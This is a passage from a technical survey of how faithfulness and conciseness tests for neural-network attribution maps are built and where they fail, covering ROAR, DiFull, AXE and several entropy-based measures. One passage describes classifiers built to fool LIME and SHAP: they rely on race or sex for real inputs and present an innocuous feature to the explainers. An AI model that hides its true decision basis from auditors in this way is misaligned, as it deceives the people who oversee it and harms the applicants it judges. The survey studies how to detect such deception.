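SaCo measures a group's importance by removing it from an otherwise complete image, as occlusion does, so it has the same weakness with redundant evidence. If each patch of the four-patch image is one group, the occlusion map scores a perfect 1, even though it assigns zero importance to a and b. The map that records what each patch adds to an empty image (0.6, 0.6, 0.3, 0) scores only 0.43, because SaCo counts the pairs a–c and b–c as wrongly ordered.

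SaCo scores also depend on K, the number of groups. ATTCAT, a method that combines attention with gradients, came sixth of ten methods with K = 5 (0.32) and second with K = 20 (0.36). Most other methods scored lower with more, smaller groups. Wu and colleagues let evaluators choose K to suit the evaluation, so two SaCo scores are comparable only if they were computed with the same K.

### Remove and retrain

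Retraining is a more expensive answer to the problem of unfamiliar images. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed the RemOve And Retrain test, or ROAR. The tester computes a map for every training and test image, replaces the highest-ranked fraction t of each image's pixels with an uninformative value, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. The score is

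ROAR(t) = accuracy on the altered test images of a network trained on the altered training images

Lower accuracy is better because it suggests that the map marked the pixels needed for the task. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each method and each value of t to average out chance differences between training runs. They also tried the test on artificial data with known informative features. Accuracy after retraining stayed level until the removal reached those features, at 75% of the input.

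The original finding attracted attention because many popular attribution methods did no better on this test than choosing pixels at random. Later experiments gave similar results. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applied ROAR to CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. With integrated gradients and two other methods, accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels were removed, but Grad-CAM did much better.

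But accuracy can be high after retraining for several reasons other than a bad map. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that the deletion test measures one model, while ROAR measures a series of new ones, so ROAR shows more about which features matter in the dataset. If the tester erased patch a from every image of the four-patch kind, the old network would rely on b, and a new network could learn to do the same. Hooker and colleagues themselves acknowledged that when variables are completely redundant, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed.

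Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, note that the retrained model can also use the positions of the missing pixels as a cue. If a map outlines a cat exactly, deleting its top pixels leaves a cat-shaped hole. The retrained model may learn to recognise that hole, so a precise map could score worse than a vague one.

ROAR also seems to give blurry maps higher scores. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* reports that one of its methods scored slightly below Grad-CAM on ROAR but caught up once its maps were blurred. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) describes this bias towards blurry maps as persistent and also finds it in ROAD, a later test that refines the fill values. Blurring a map adds no information about the network, so the higher score is hard to count as greater faithfulness.

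### Why ROAR underrates signed maps

Cai and colleagues (AAAI 2026) trace part of the poor results to an unrealistic assumption in the protocol. ROAR assumes that removing the features that matter most to the model leaves almost no information about the label. They write this as I(N∖S; y) ≈ 0, where N is the full set of features, S is the set removed, y is the label, and I measures the information the remaining features carry about the label. But a trained network doesn't necessarily use all the informative features in the data. Even if a map perfectly identifies the features the network used, removing them can leave plenty of information for a new network to learn from.

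In their main example, ROAR removes pixels in order from highest to lowest attribution, so pixels with strongly negative attributions stay in the image until the end. These pixels are often informative. A feature may get a negative value for "kite" because it is even better evidence for another class. Once ROAR has removed the stronger evidence for "kite", the retrained network can use this feature to recognise kites.

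A feature can lower the probability of the right class even when it raises that class's score. Networks usually convert class scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials for all classes. Suppose an image shows a kite, and the only two classes, "kite" and "bird", have equal scores, so each has a probability of 0.5. If a feature then adds 1 to the score for "kite" and 2 to the score for "bird", the probability of "kite" falls to 0.27. A faithful map of that probability has to give the feature a negative value, even though the feature may well lie on the kite itself.

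The simplest repair is to rank pixels by the absolute value of their attribution, which Cai and colleagues call |ROAR|. In one comparison using integrated gradients, with 90% of the features removed, this brought retrained accuracy to 6% below that of random removal, as expected of an informative map. However, |ROAR| still leaves redundant features in the image. They therefore prefer keep and retrain (KEAR), which keeps the highest-ranked features, removes the rest, and counts a high retrained accuracy as good. KEAR tests whether the map identifies useful features without requiring it to identify all of them.

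Another version, KAFT-C, fine-tunes only the original network's last layer, which turns internal features into class scores. This keeps the test closer to the model whose predictions the maps explain. KAFT-C is also about 100 times faster than KEAR when it uses a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes.

Cai and colleagues compared the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients on three small image datasets, with 90% of the features removed. Under ROAR, all three methods did worse than removing features at random, as in the original study, and their order varied by dataset. When they kept the top features instead, integrated gradients came first on every dataset.

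The ImageNet test combines KAFT-C with its opposite, which removes the features with the largest absolute attributions and then fine-tunes the last layer. The score is the area between the two accuracy curves, so higher is better and a random map should score about zero.

| Method | ResNet-50 (convolutional) | Swin-T (transformer) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 2.84 | −5.02 |
| SmoothGrad | 9.58 | 14.43 |
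| Gradient × input | 13.04 | 2.14 |
| Integrated gradients | 21.50 | 3.31 |
| Expected gradients | 20.73 | 15.59 |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | 30.07 | 30.05 |

Expected gradients average over many baselines, and the smoothed version of integrated gradients adds noise to the points along the path. The collapse of ordinary integrated gradients on Swin-T is the most informative result. Cai and colleagues suggest that the gradient may be almost flat along most of the straight path from the baseline to the input, or that contributions may cancel along it. Their example is the function (x₁ − x₂)² at the point (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0). The function is zero along the whole path, so both variables get an attribution of zero, although changing either one alone would change the output.

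The case for the correction is good but partly circular. Cai and colleagues expected integrated gradients to win because of its theory, and they treat results that match this expectation as a sign that the new tests work. Their fill value is also the baseline that integrated gradients uses, which could give it an advantage over methods without a baseline. The Swin-T result counts against the strongest form of this worry, because integrated gradients scored very low there.

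### Randomising the weights

Adebayo and colleagues introduced a much simpler check in 2018. The tester computes a map, replaces some or all of the network's learned weights with random numbers, computes the map again for the same image, and compares the two. With M for the method, θ for the learned weights and θ′ for the randomised ones, the quantity of interest is

similarity( M(x, θ), M(x, θ′) )

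where the similarity may be a rank correlation between pixels. It should be low. The assumption is that a map of what the network learned must change when the learning is wiped out. A method that merely traces the edges in a photograph would give the same map both times and fail. Geirhos and colleagues recall that many existing saliency methods failed such checks, and that this prompted the development of more reliable ones.

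Passing the check means little, though, because a method that draws fresh random numbers each time produces maps with near-zero similarity and also passes. Failure can be ambiguous too, because some methods multiply by the input. For example, two integrated gradients maps of the same photograph, computed with a black baseline, are both zero at the black pixels, whatever the weights are. The check can expose a method that ignores the network, but it can't rank the methods that pass.

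### Networks and images with known evidence

Covering a patch does not guarantee that it stops influencing the output, since the network may still react to the shape and position of the cover. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, cut the connections instead. In their DiFull test, four photographs form a 2 × 2 grid, and each one goes through the convolutional layers separately to its own copy of the final classification layer. The score for the class in the top left cannot depend on the other three photographs, so any attribution there is certainly wrong. The measure is the share of positive attribution in the right place:

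L = (positive attribution inside the cell) / (positive attribution in the whole grid)

A perfect map scores 1 and a uniform map scores 0.25. The bottom right photograph shows the same class as the top left one, to catch methods that highlight anything typical of the class whether or not the network used it.

Grad-CAM failed this test on two convolutional networks, VGG19 and ResNet-152. It uses only one weight per feature map, so it cannot distinguish the copy that influenced the output from the one that did not, and it highlighted both. Occlusion did well because covering a disconnected photograph does not change the output.

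RISE scored poorly. Rao and colleagues attribute this to its random masks, because an irrelevant pixel can get credit when it is visible together with relevant ones. RISE's formula also gives an irrelevant pixel a value equal to the model's average prediction over all masks, which is above zero. RISE's low score may therefore be partly due to treating these values as absolute amounts when they are only meant for comparison.

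Methods that work backwards through the network, including the plain gradient and integrated gradients, scored almost perfectly on DiFull. The gradient with respect to a disconnected photograph is exactly zero, so these methods cannot give it any credit. A map that scattered its attribution at random within the correct cell would also score 1. DiFull can therefore show that a method credits pixels that could not have mattered, but not whether it divides credit correctly among those that could.

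In a related test, the grid pointing game, the network takes the whole grid as input. When Rao and colleagues applied the backward methods to the input pixels, most put almost as much positive attribution outside the correct cell as inside it. At the last convolutional layer, where Grad-CAM is normally applied, integrated gradients did about as well as Grad-CAM. The usual comparison between these two methods is therefore partly a comparison between explaining a whole network and explaining only its final layers. The pointing game can also penalise a faithful map, because a network may use features of one dog as evidence for another breed elsewhere in the grid.

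Rao and colleagues concede that typical networks are not arranged like DiFull. They got similar results with a version that keeps the connections from neighbouring photographs where the network's filters overlap them. The test still assumes that a method behaves on the rebuilt network as it does on the original. This assumption is a particular concern for relevance propagation. The method did well on DiFull, but Rao and colleagues note that it could send relevance into the disconnected region of a differently built network that computes the same function.

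Synthetic images let testers control the evidence without altering the network. FunnyBirds, a dataset by Hesse and colleagues, consists of computer-drawn birds made of separate parts such as beaks, wings and feet. To remove a wing, the tester redraws the bird without it, which leaves no grey hole, and the training images can include birds with missing parts. The change in output then measures the importance of a whole part fairly cleanly. However, the networks learn a simple artificial task, and a method that does well on cartoon birds may do worse on photographs, where the evidence is harder to separate.

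### Feature visualisations

Geirhos and colleagues judge feature visualisations by a different standard. They call a visualisation method unreliable if someone can change a unit's picture without changing how the unit behaves on relevant data. The circuit they add to a network can, for example, make a unit respond to photographs as a feather unit would and to synthetic images as a doughnut unit would. Activation maximisation starts from noise, and the circuit's classifier labels the image synthetic at every step. The optimisation therefore produces a picture of a doughnut, even though the only photographs the unit responds to are those of feathers.

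Their second manipulation, which needs no classifier, adds an extra filter to each unit, with an offset so negative that the filter stays inactive on natural images. Optimised images excite units far more strongly than photographs do, so they activate the filter, which then dominates the picture. This made the visualisations of all 512 units in a layer of ResNet-50 look nearly the same, with no change in accuracy.

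For ordinary networks, Geirhos and colleagues devised a check that compares each layer's activations for a class's visualisation with its activations for photographs of that class. They scaled the similarity so that 1 is typical for two photographs of the same class and 0 for photographs of different classes. In the first two thirds of Inception-V1, the visualisations scored about 0, so the activations for a "cat" visualisation were no more like those for a cat photograph than the activations for a pizza photograph were. The similarity rose only in the last third.

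Geirhos and colleagues argue that layers which respond to parts of objects should treat a good visualisation much like a photograph, even if its colours and textures are odd. They accept that these differences in style may matter in the early layers. The experiment covers one visualisation method and the last layer's units in one network, so it shows a problem with a standard technique but not how far the problem extends.

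Geirhos and colleagues also prove a more general mathematical result. Suppose a user knows which images produce a unit's highest and lowest activations, and knows those two values, f_max and f_min. Guessing the midpoint for any new image gives an error of at most (f_max − f_min)/2. The researchers prove that no procedure can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general, because another network can have the same extremes and behave differently everywhere else. No procedure can even guarantee a correct answer about whether a new image's activation will be closer to the maximum or the minimum. Guarantees exist only for very simple functions, such as a straight line in one variable. These results concern the worst case. Visualisations may still suggest good hypotheses about real units, and the researchers recommend using them for that purpose.

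*IntActEval* has a narrower definition of faithfulness, under which the best visualisation is the one that activates the chosen part of the network most. Each method starts from random noise and takes 250 steps. After every step t, the tester measures the average activation aₜ of the last convolutional layer, and the score is the area under the curve:

score = Σ (aₜ + aₜ₊₁)/2, over all steps

The study compared five methods on seven convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, with ten runs for each combination. The first method was plain gradient ascent, and the second added random noise to the image at each step. The third occasionally shifted and rotated the image. The fourth used blurring and similar operations to suppress fine detail, and the fifth combined the third and fourth. Adding noise scored highest on five networks and plain ascent on the other two. The combined method, which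 suppresses noise the most, came last overall. Training the networks to resist adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to cause errors, made no statistically significant difference to the scores.

The definition nearly guarantees this ranking. Plain gradient ascent follows the gradient of the activation that the score adds up, while the shifting and blurring methods give up some activation for a more natural image. The study concludes that the networks have learned to treat noise as an important feature, but the scores alone cannot show that noise matters when the networks classify photographs. The definition also conflicts with the findings of Geirhos and colleagues. In their altered ResNet-50, the misleading pictures arise because they activate the units so strongly, so a score based on activation would tend to rate them highly.

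## Whether faithfulness tests can be trusted

Faithfulness tests often give conflicting rankings of the same attribution methods. Vandersmissen and Oramas (2024), in *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, scored eight methods on ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50 network. Integrated gradients came first on the deletion test and seventh on each of the other five measures, which included the insertion test and the Pointing Game. Sarpong and Commey report that Tomsett and colleagues had already found that the top method on one measure is often at the bottom on another, and that some measures depend strongly on settings whose influence the designers had not documented.

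Either the tests measure different things, or some of them measure faithfulness poorly. Since there is no complete, correct explanation to check them against, the evidence has to come from the logic of the tests and from cases where part of the correct explanation is known.

### The choices inside a test

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, write many of the existing tests in one common form, which they call the faithfulness functional:

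Faith(e; x, s) = A[ℓ(ω; s)], over comparisons ω drawn from ν

Here e is the explanation, x is the input, and s is the model's score for the output that e explains. The distribution ν determines the comparisons, which are the altered inputs x′ on which the tester runs the model. The assessment ℓ measures how well each comparison fits the explanation, using the scores s(x) and s(x′). The aggregation A combines the assessments into one number, usually by averaging them. The table shows five of the eight measures rewritten in this way.

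| Measure | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random changes to the input | Minus the squared error of the change that the attributions predict | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Removal of random sets of n features | Drop in score, paired with the summed attributions | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Removal of the chosen features | Drop in score | One comparison |
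| Sufficiency | Removal of all other features | Minus the drop in score | One comparison |
| Insertion area | Growing sets of top-ranked features | Score | Mean |

The test in each row checks a different claim about the model. Comprehensiveness tests whether the output depends on the chosen features, and sufficiency tests whether those features are enough to produce it. An attribution map doesn't specify which claim is meant, so the tester has to decide which one to test.

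Shanklin and colleagues call two measures rank-non-equivalent if, for some model and input, they rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They use a single example to prove this for every pairing of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. The example is a model with four features and a score of 20 when all are present. Removing features 1 to 4 one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Infidelity uses these four removals, and the other two measures use the top two features of each explanation.

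| Attributions | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each map scores best on one measure. The first matches the four drops exactly, but features 1 and 2 alone give a score of only 1. Features 2 and 3 alone give 7, the highest of the three pairs. Removing features 3 and 4 lowers the score most, because it leaves only features 1 and 2. The model is also fairly ordinary, since adding a feature never lowers its score.

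The proof shows that such reversals can happen, but not why they happen in practice. Shanklin and colleagues consider three possible causes. Researchers may have rival ideas of what faithfulness is, they may share one idea but fill in its open details differently, or they may measure the same fully specified quantity with procedures that make different errors. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the open details account for most of the disagreement, because all eight measures judge an explanation by the model's scores on the input and the comparison points, but differ in what the explanation is taken to mean.

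This argument is weaker than the proof. The functional only covers assessments based on those scores, so they share a standard partly because other assessments are excluded. ROAR, for example, is left out because it retrains the model. A measure can also be clearly defined and still be a poor test of the claim it is supposed to check. Shanklin and colleagues allow that the choice of what replaces a removed feature may be an open detail in some settings and a source of error in others.

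### Choosing a test to suit a purpose

They advise choosing the components that suit the explanation's use and publishing the reasons along with the score. The reasons can come from the explanation's form, the rules that govern it and its purpose.

Shanklin and colleagues use the example of the notice that a US lender must send to someone it refuses credit, stating the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed selecting the reasons by Shapley value, relative to the profile of an approved applicant. Shanklin and colleagues show that this amounts to picking the notice with the highest score on a version of faithfulness correlation. They then ask whether the purpose of the notice supports that score. The purpose does support a reference profile close to the approval threshold, because the notice should tell applicants where they fell short. The Wells Fargo researchers allowed for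 such a profile but used a more favourable one in their illustration.

The purpose of an explanation gives less guidance on factors that act together. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments and recent credit inquiries independently add 3 and 2.5. The Shapley value assigns 2 to each interacting factor, so a notice that lists the top two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. But correcting either interacting factor alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

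Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone is also flawed, because if either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one changes nothing and neither gets credit. Patches a and b of the four-patch image have the same problem under occlusion. Shanklin and colleagues leave the matter open, so their framework can narrow the choice of test but not settle it. The framework is harder to apply to a general benchmark, whose users have many different purposes.

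### Diagnosticity

Another approach is to try a test on pairs of explanations whose order is known. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, define the diagnosticity of a test F as

D(F) = P(F scores u as more faithful than v, given that u is more faithful than v)

Nobody can be sure which of two real explanations is more faithful, so the study uses pairs in which u is better with a probability above 1 − ε. It proves that this changes the diagnosticity by less than ε. In these pairs, u comes from an attribution method such as LIME or integrated gradients, and v gives every word a random number between 0 and 1. The study used three text datasets and two classifiers, the transformer BERT and a convolutional network, with 8,000 pairs for each combination of dataset and classifier. The table shows averages over the datasets,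 and its last column gives the number of times the model must be run per explanation.

| Test | BERT | Convolutional network | Model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Correlation between importance and probability as words are added, least important first | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Correlation between importance and probability as single words are removed | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
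| Share of words to remove before the predicted class changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Whether removing the top word changes the predicted class | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

A coin toss would score 50%. Even the best tests failed to rank a real method's map above random numbers in about one pair in four. The last row makes its test look worse than it is, because removing one word rarely changes the predicted class. Most pairs therefore tie, and a tie counts as a failure.

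Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency because they have the highest diagnosticity and need little computation. The recommendation depends on the methods' maps being nearly always more faithful than random ones, which is plausible, but nobody measured ε. If ε were 0.1, a measured diagnosticity of 76% would mean a true value anywhere between 66% and 86%. Also, one of the methods that supplied u is occlusion applied to words, which uses the same operation as comprehensiveness, so the pairs may favour removal tests.

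Telling a map from noise is also a weak requirement for a test, because two tests can both meet it and still rank good methods in opposite orders. For one sentence from a film review, LIME ranked last of four methods and word-by-word occlusion ranked first on sufficiency, but LIME ranked first and occlusion last on the share of words needed to change the class.

### Reliability across images

A test is reliable if it gives consistent results, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Researchers who test explanations, like psychologists who design questionnaires, have no known correct answers to compare their results with. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024) therefore uses statistics from psychology. Its test images are 2 × 2 mosaics of photographs, two from the target class and two from other classes. Its main measure, precision,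 is the share of positive attribution that falls on the target-class photographs.

They treat each mosaic as a judge that ranks the attribution methods, and measure the judges' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means that every mosaic gives the same ranking, and 0 means that the rankings look random. With ResNet-50, precision reached 0.88 on mosaics of cats and sports cars and 0.71 on mosaics from all ImageNet classes. With the smaller VGG11 network it stayed below 0.6. A ranking from one set of images should therefore carry over fairly well to new images for ResNet-50, but less well for VGG11.

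They also checked whether the same mosaics get low scores whatever the method. The rank correlations were mostly below 0.8, with no clear pattern. Some were close to 1 on mosaics of two similar dog breeds, but all the methods did badly on those mosaics, so the agreement probably reflects a common failure.

Despite high reliability, the measures usually ranked the methods differently, and no method did well on all of them. Reliability also does not make a measure valid. Fresz and colleagues point out that a method highlighting a single pixel could get perfect scores and still be useless.

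Neither statistic covers repeated runs of the same test, which can give different results when the test uses random sets of features, random fill values or randomly chosen photographs. Fresz and colleagues suggest repeating the whole experiment, including the construction of the mosaics, to reduce any bias from the choice of images. Vandersmissen and Oramas use a related check, the rank correlation between different settings of one test. This check is needed because settings can change how a test ranks methods, as the number of pixel groups does in SaCo.

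### Inputs unlike the training data

The most common objection to removal tests, already raised against deletion curves, is that the score may fall because the input is damaged and not because evidence is missing. Researchers call the region of realistic inputs the data manifold, and a photograph with grey holes in it is off-manifold.

The value used to fill removed pixels can considerably change how a deletion test ranks methods. ROAD differs from the ordinary deletion test in filling each removed pixel with an estimate from its neighbours plus some noise, instead of a uniform value. The scores that Vandersmissen and Oramas report give a rank correlation of −0.33 between these two tests, compared with 0.90 between ROAD and the insertion test. These are rough figures from eight methods and one network, but integrated gradients falls from first to seventh when the fill changes.

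This does not prove that the deletion test is faulty. Integrated gradients tends to scatter its high values over single pixels. The deletion test covers those pixels with a uniform value, which speckles the photograph and could lower the score whatever the pixels showed. But ROAD can restore much of a scattered pixel's content from its neighbours, so it may remove little of the evidence.

A similar problem arises with text. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) argues that perturbation tests can penalise a method unfairly because the amount of information they destroy depends on how the method distributes its scores. It proposes correcting the test results for the expected information loss.

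### AXE

*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) avoids altered inputs. Its on-manifold principle requires that an explanation's score stay the same if the model's behaviour changes only on unrealistic inputs. Its test, AXE, measures how well an explanation's highest-ranked features predict the model's output on real data.

For each data point, AXE keeps the n features with the largest absolute attributions. It finds the k other data points closest to it on those features, and uses the model's outputs for these neighbours to predict the model's output for the original point. The score is the share of correct predictions.

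In their example, a model outputs 1 if feature X₁ is positive and 0 otherwise, and ignores X₂. The data form four clusters, around (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2). For the point (2, 2), if the explanation is X₁, the neighbours all have X₁ near 2 and an output of 1, so the prediction is correct. If the explanation is X₂, the neighbours come from the clusters around (2, 2) and (−2, 2), and their outputs average about 0.5.

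A perturbation test called PGI does worse here. It adds random noise to the features ranked as important and measures how much the output changes. Small noise never moves X₁ from 2 to below zero, so both explanations score 0. Larger noise separates their scores, but many of the resulting points no longer resemble the data.

The strongest evidence for AXE comes from models built to fool LIME and SHAP. These models base their decisions on a protected attribute such as race or sex when given real data, but behave differently on the synthetic inputs that LIME and SHAP use, so both methods name an innocuous feature, the foil, as the most important. Rawal and colleagues compared explanations that name the protected attribute with explanations that name a foil, in ten set-ups on credit and criminal-justice data. AXE scored the true explanations higher in all ten, PGI in seven, and PGU, which perturbs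 the features ranked as unimportant, in three. For one credit model, PGI gave the foil 0.148 and the protected attribute 0.032, while AXE gave them 0.680 and 1.000.

The paper attributes these failures to a design that the test shares with the explanation methods. LIME and SHAP rely on the model's outputs on synthetic points, and PGI checks explanations on similar points, so a model that fools the methods can also fool the test. In a separate comparison on the OpenXAI benchmark, PGI and PGU also ranked random attributions fairly high.

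AXE also has a serious weakness, because it measures which features predict the output, not which ones the model uses. On the X-rays where every tumour comes with a small cross, the tumour and the cross predict the label equally well. AXE would therefore give a map of the tumour the same score as a map of the cross, although the network detects only the cross. The experiment with deceptive models does not test such cases, since AXE's scores of 0.68 to 0.77 for the foils show that they were clearly poorer predictors than the protected attribute.

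The same weakness creates a conflict between two principles in the follow-up paper by Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*. A Rashomon set is a group of models that make similar predictions on the data. Under one principle, evaluations should favour different explanations for models that reach the same predictions by different mechanisms. The other, the on-manifold principle, prevents AXE from using inputs outside the data, so it cannot distinguish two models that agree on every data point.

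Both papers deal only with tabular data, where a column means the same thing in every row. AXE would be hard to apply to photographs, because the pixel at a given position can show an ear in one image and grass in another.

### Why unrealistic inputs may count

A defender of removal tests can reply that a network is a function defined for all possible inputs, so its response to a photograph with part removed is as much a fact about the network as its response to the original. Unusual inputs also occur in practice, for example when dirt covers part of a lens or someone tampers with an image.

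An unrealistic input may be the only way to separate features that always occur together. If a cross appears on every training X-ray that shows a tumour, erasing only the cross makes an image unlike any in the training set, and the network's output on that image can reveal that it depends on the cross. The faithfulness functional allows such inputs because the tester can choose any comparison points, realistic or not.

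The reply is convincing when the map is meant to show what would happen if part of the input were missing, but less so when it is meant to show how the network processed the intact image, since a damaged image may set off different computations. In the deceptive credit models, the foil may well drive the output on synthetic inputs, but a rejected applicant wants to know why their real application was turned down.

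The reply also doesn't justify any particular fill value, since a grey square is only one of countless ways to leave the data manifold. Training the network on images with missing parts, as in FunnyBirds, makes removal realistic, but the test then applies to that network and not necessarily to one trained in the usual way.

### Telling different properties from errors

Some disagreement between tests is legitimate. On the four-patch image, where fill values cause no problem, sufficiency and comprehensiveness still give different maps the best score, because they measure different things when patches are redundant.

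*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) scored 116 features that a sparse autoencoder had extracted from a trained model's activations, then changed each feature to measure its effect. In the linear version of the experiment, the attributions from SHAP and integrated gradients had a correlation of 0.26 with the effects on a test of importance, but −0.05 on a test that also took direction into account. The attributions gave some indication of which features mattered, but not of the direction of their effect on the output.

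Other disagreements are errors. PGI was wrong in three of the ten deceptive set-ups when judged on what drives decisions about real applicants. Models with a known mechanism provide the clearest evidence of such errors, because a test that scores a false explanation above a true one has failed for the question being asked. But these models are simple or artificial, and a test that passes on them may still fail on an ordinary network.

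On ordinary networks, a tester can compare versions of a test that address the same question. If changing only the fill value or the amount of noise reverses the ranking, at least one version is wrong. The gap between deletion and ROAD suggests this kind of error. The intervention also has to match what the attributions describe. In the experiment with the 116 features, the attributions were about the last token, and the measured importance scores were higher when the intervention changed only that token than when it changed every token. Agreement between tests is weaker evidence than it seems, since tests with the same flaw will also agree.

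Deletion and insertion tests may conflict because the evidence in an image is redundant or because the tests damage the image. If redundancy is the cause, the conflict should be concentrated in images with redundant parts and should remain after the network has been trained to handle missing parts. If damage is the cause, this training should reduce the conflict. A dataset like FunnyBirds would allow this experiment because the tester can control how many of a bird's parts indicate the same class.

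## Interpretability scored as conciseness

Faithfulness tests must run the model, but most interpretability scores in benchmark suites need only the finished map. The usual reason for scoring smaller explanations as more interpretable is that people can take in only so much information. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) argues that an explanation using every feature may be faithful but too difficult to understand, especially if there are many features. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey of explanations for object detectors, claims that a focused map is easier to understand because it gives the viewer less information to process. Few papers test this link, and *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (2025) is unusual in openly calling it an assumption.

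### What the measures compute

The simplest measure is the share of the input that the explanation retains. If the explanation is a set of regions, this is their area divided by the area of the image. If it is a map with graded scores, the tester must first choose a threshold. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) counts the share of tokens with an absolute score of at least 0.1. Lower is better unless the share is zero, which means no token reached the threshold. *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers* (2023) instead counts the share of scores below 5% of the map's maximum, so higher is better.

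Entropy and the Gini index need no threshold. Both start by turning the attributions into shares of the total:

pᵢ = |aᵢ| / Σⱼ |aⱼ|

The entropy is then

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

It is 0 if one part has all the attribution, and ln d if d parts have equal amounts. With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat. The Gini index is best known as a measure of income inequality, and *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) applied it to attribution maps. With the shares sorted from smallest to largest, so that p₍ₖ₎ is the k-th smallest, the index is

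G = 1 − 2 Σₖ p₍ₖ₎ (d − k + 0.5)/d

A concise map has low entropy and a high Gini index.

A map that gives the four patches of the toy image shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 has an entropy of 0.7 × 0.357 + 3 × 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.94 nats. For the Gini index, the three small shares have weights of 0.875, 0.625 and 0.375, and the large one has 0.125. The weighted sum is 0.275, so the index is 1 − 2 × 0.275 = 0.45. The table compares this map with four others.

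| Attribution of a, b, c, d | Entropy (nats) | Gini index | Share of patches above 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.45 | 100% |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 | 0.94 | 0.45 | 100% |
| 0.79, 0.07, 0.07, 0.07 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 100% |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 50% |

The map in the third row puts most of its attribution on d, which has no effect on the class score. It scores as well as the map that puts most on a, because none of these measures uses the model. A conciseness score therefore doesn't measure whether a map is faithful to the model. The measures can also disagree about which map is more concise. In the last two rows, the Gini index gives the better score to the map with one dominant patch, and entropy gives it to the map with two.

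*Class-Discriminative Attention Maps* suggests that measures of conciseness and faithfulness are unrelated. Relevance propagation had the lowest compactness of all the methods compared (0.48) but did well on correctness. Integrated gradients had a compactness of 0.84 but did poorly on both correctness and class discrimination.

To improve the conciseness score of any method, a developer could also simply square every value of its map and rescale the result. For the map (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), this lowers the entropy from 0.94 to 0.28 and raises the Gini index from 0.45 to 0.69. The ranking of the patches stays the same, so the deletion and insertion scores do too.

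Scores for maps with different numbers of parts are hard to compare. The highest possible entropy is 3.9 nats for a map of 49 regions but 10.8 for a map of 224 × 224 pixels. *DocXEval* (2026), a benchmark for models that read documents, therefore normalises the entropy so that a uniform map scores about 1 whatever the number of parts. The Gini index has a milder version of this problem. Its maximum for a map of d parts is 1 − 1/d, which is nearly 1 for a pixel map but 0.75 for a map of four patches.

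Neither measure depends on where the highlighted pixels are. A hundred bright pixels get the same score whether they form one spot or are scattered across the picture, although a viewer would find the spot much easier to read. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) used an early alternative that partly captures this. It saved the heat maps as compressed image files and compared their sizes, since noise compresses badly. On ImageNet, the average file was 154 KB for relevance propagation and 177 KB for a gradient method. However, a smooth map of the wrong region would also produce a small file.

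Effective complexity, a measure by Nguyen and Martínez, does use the model. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) defines it as the smallest number of important features that must remain for the model's expected loss to stay within a chosen tolerance. Suppose the tolerance for the four-patch image is a class score of at least 0.9. Map 1 then needs only its top two patches, and Map 2 needs its top three. A map that ranks d first needs at least three. Effective complexity thus penalises the misplaced map, which entropy and the Gini index do not, but only because it partly measures faithfulness. A suite that reports it under interpretability, next to a separate faithfulness score, counts some evidence twice.

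### Searching for minimal evidence

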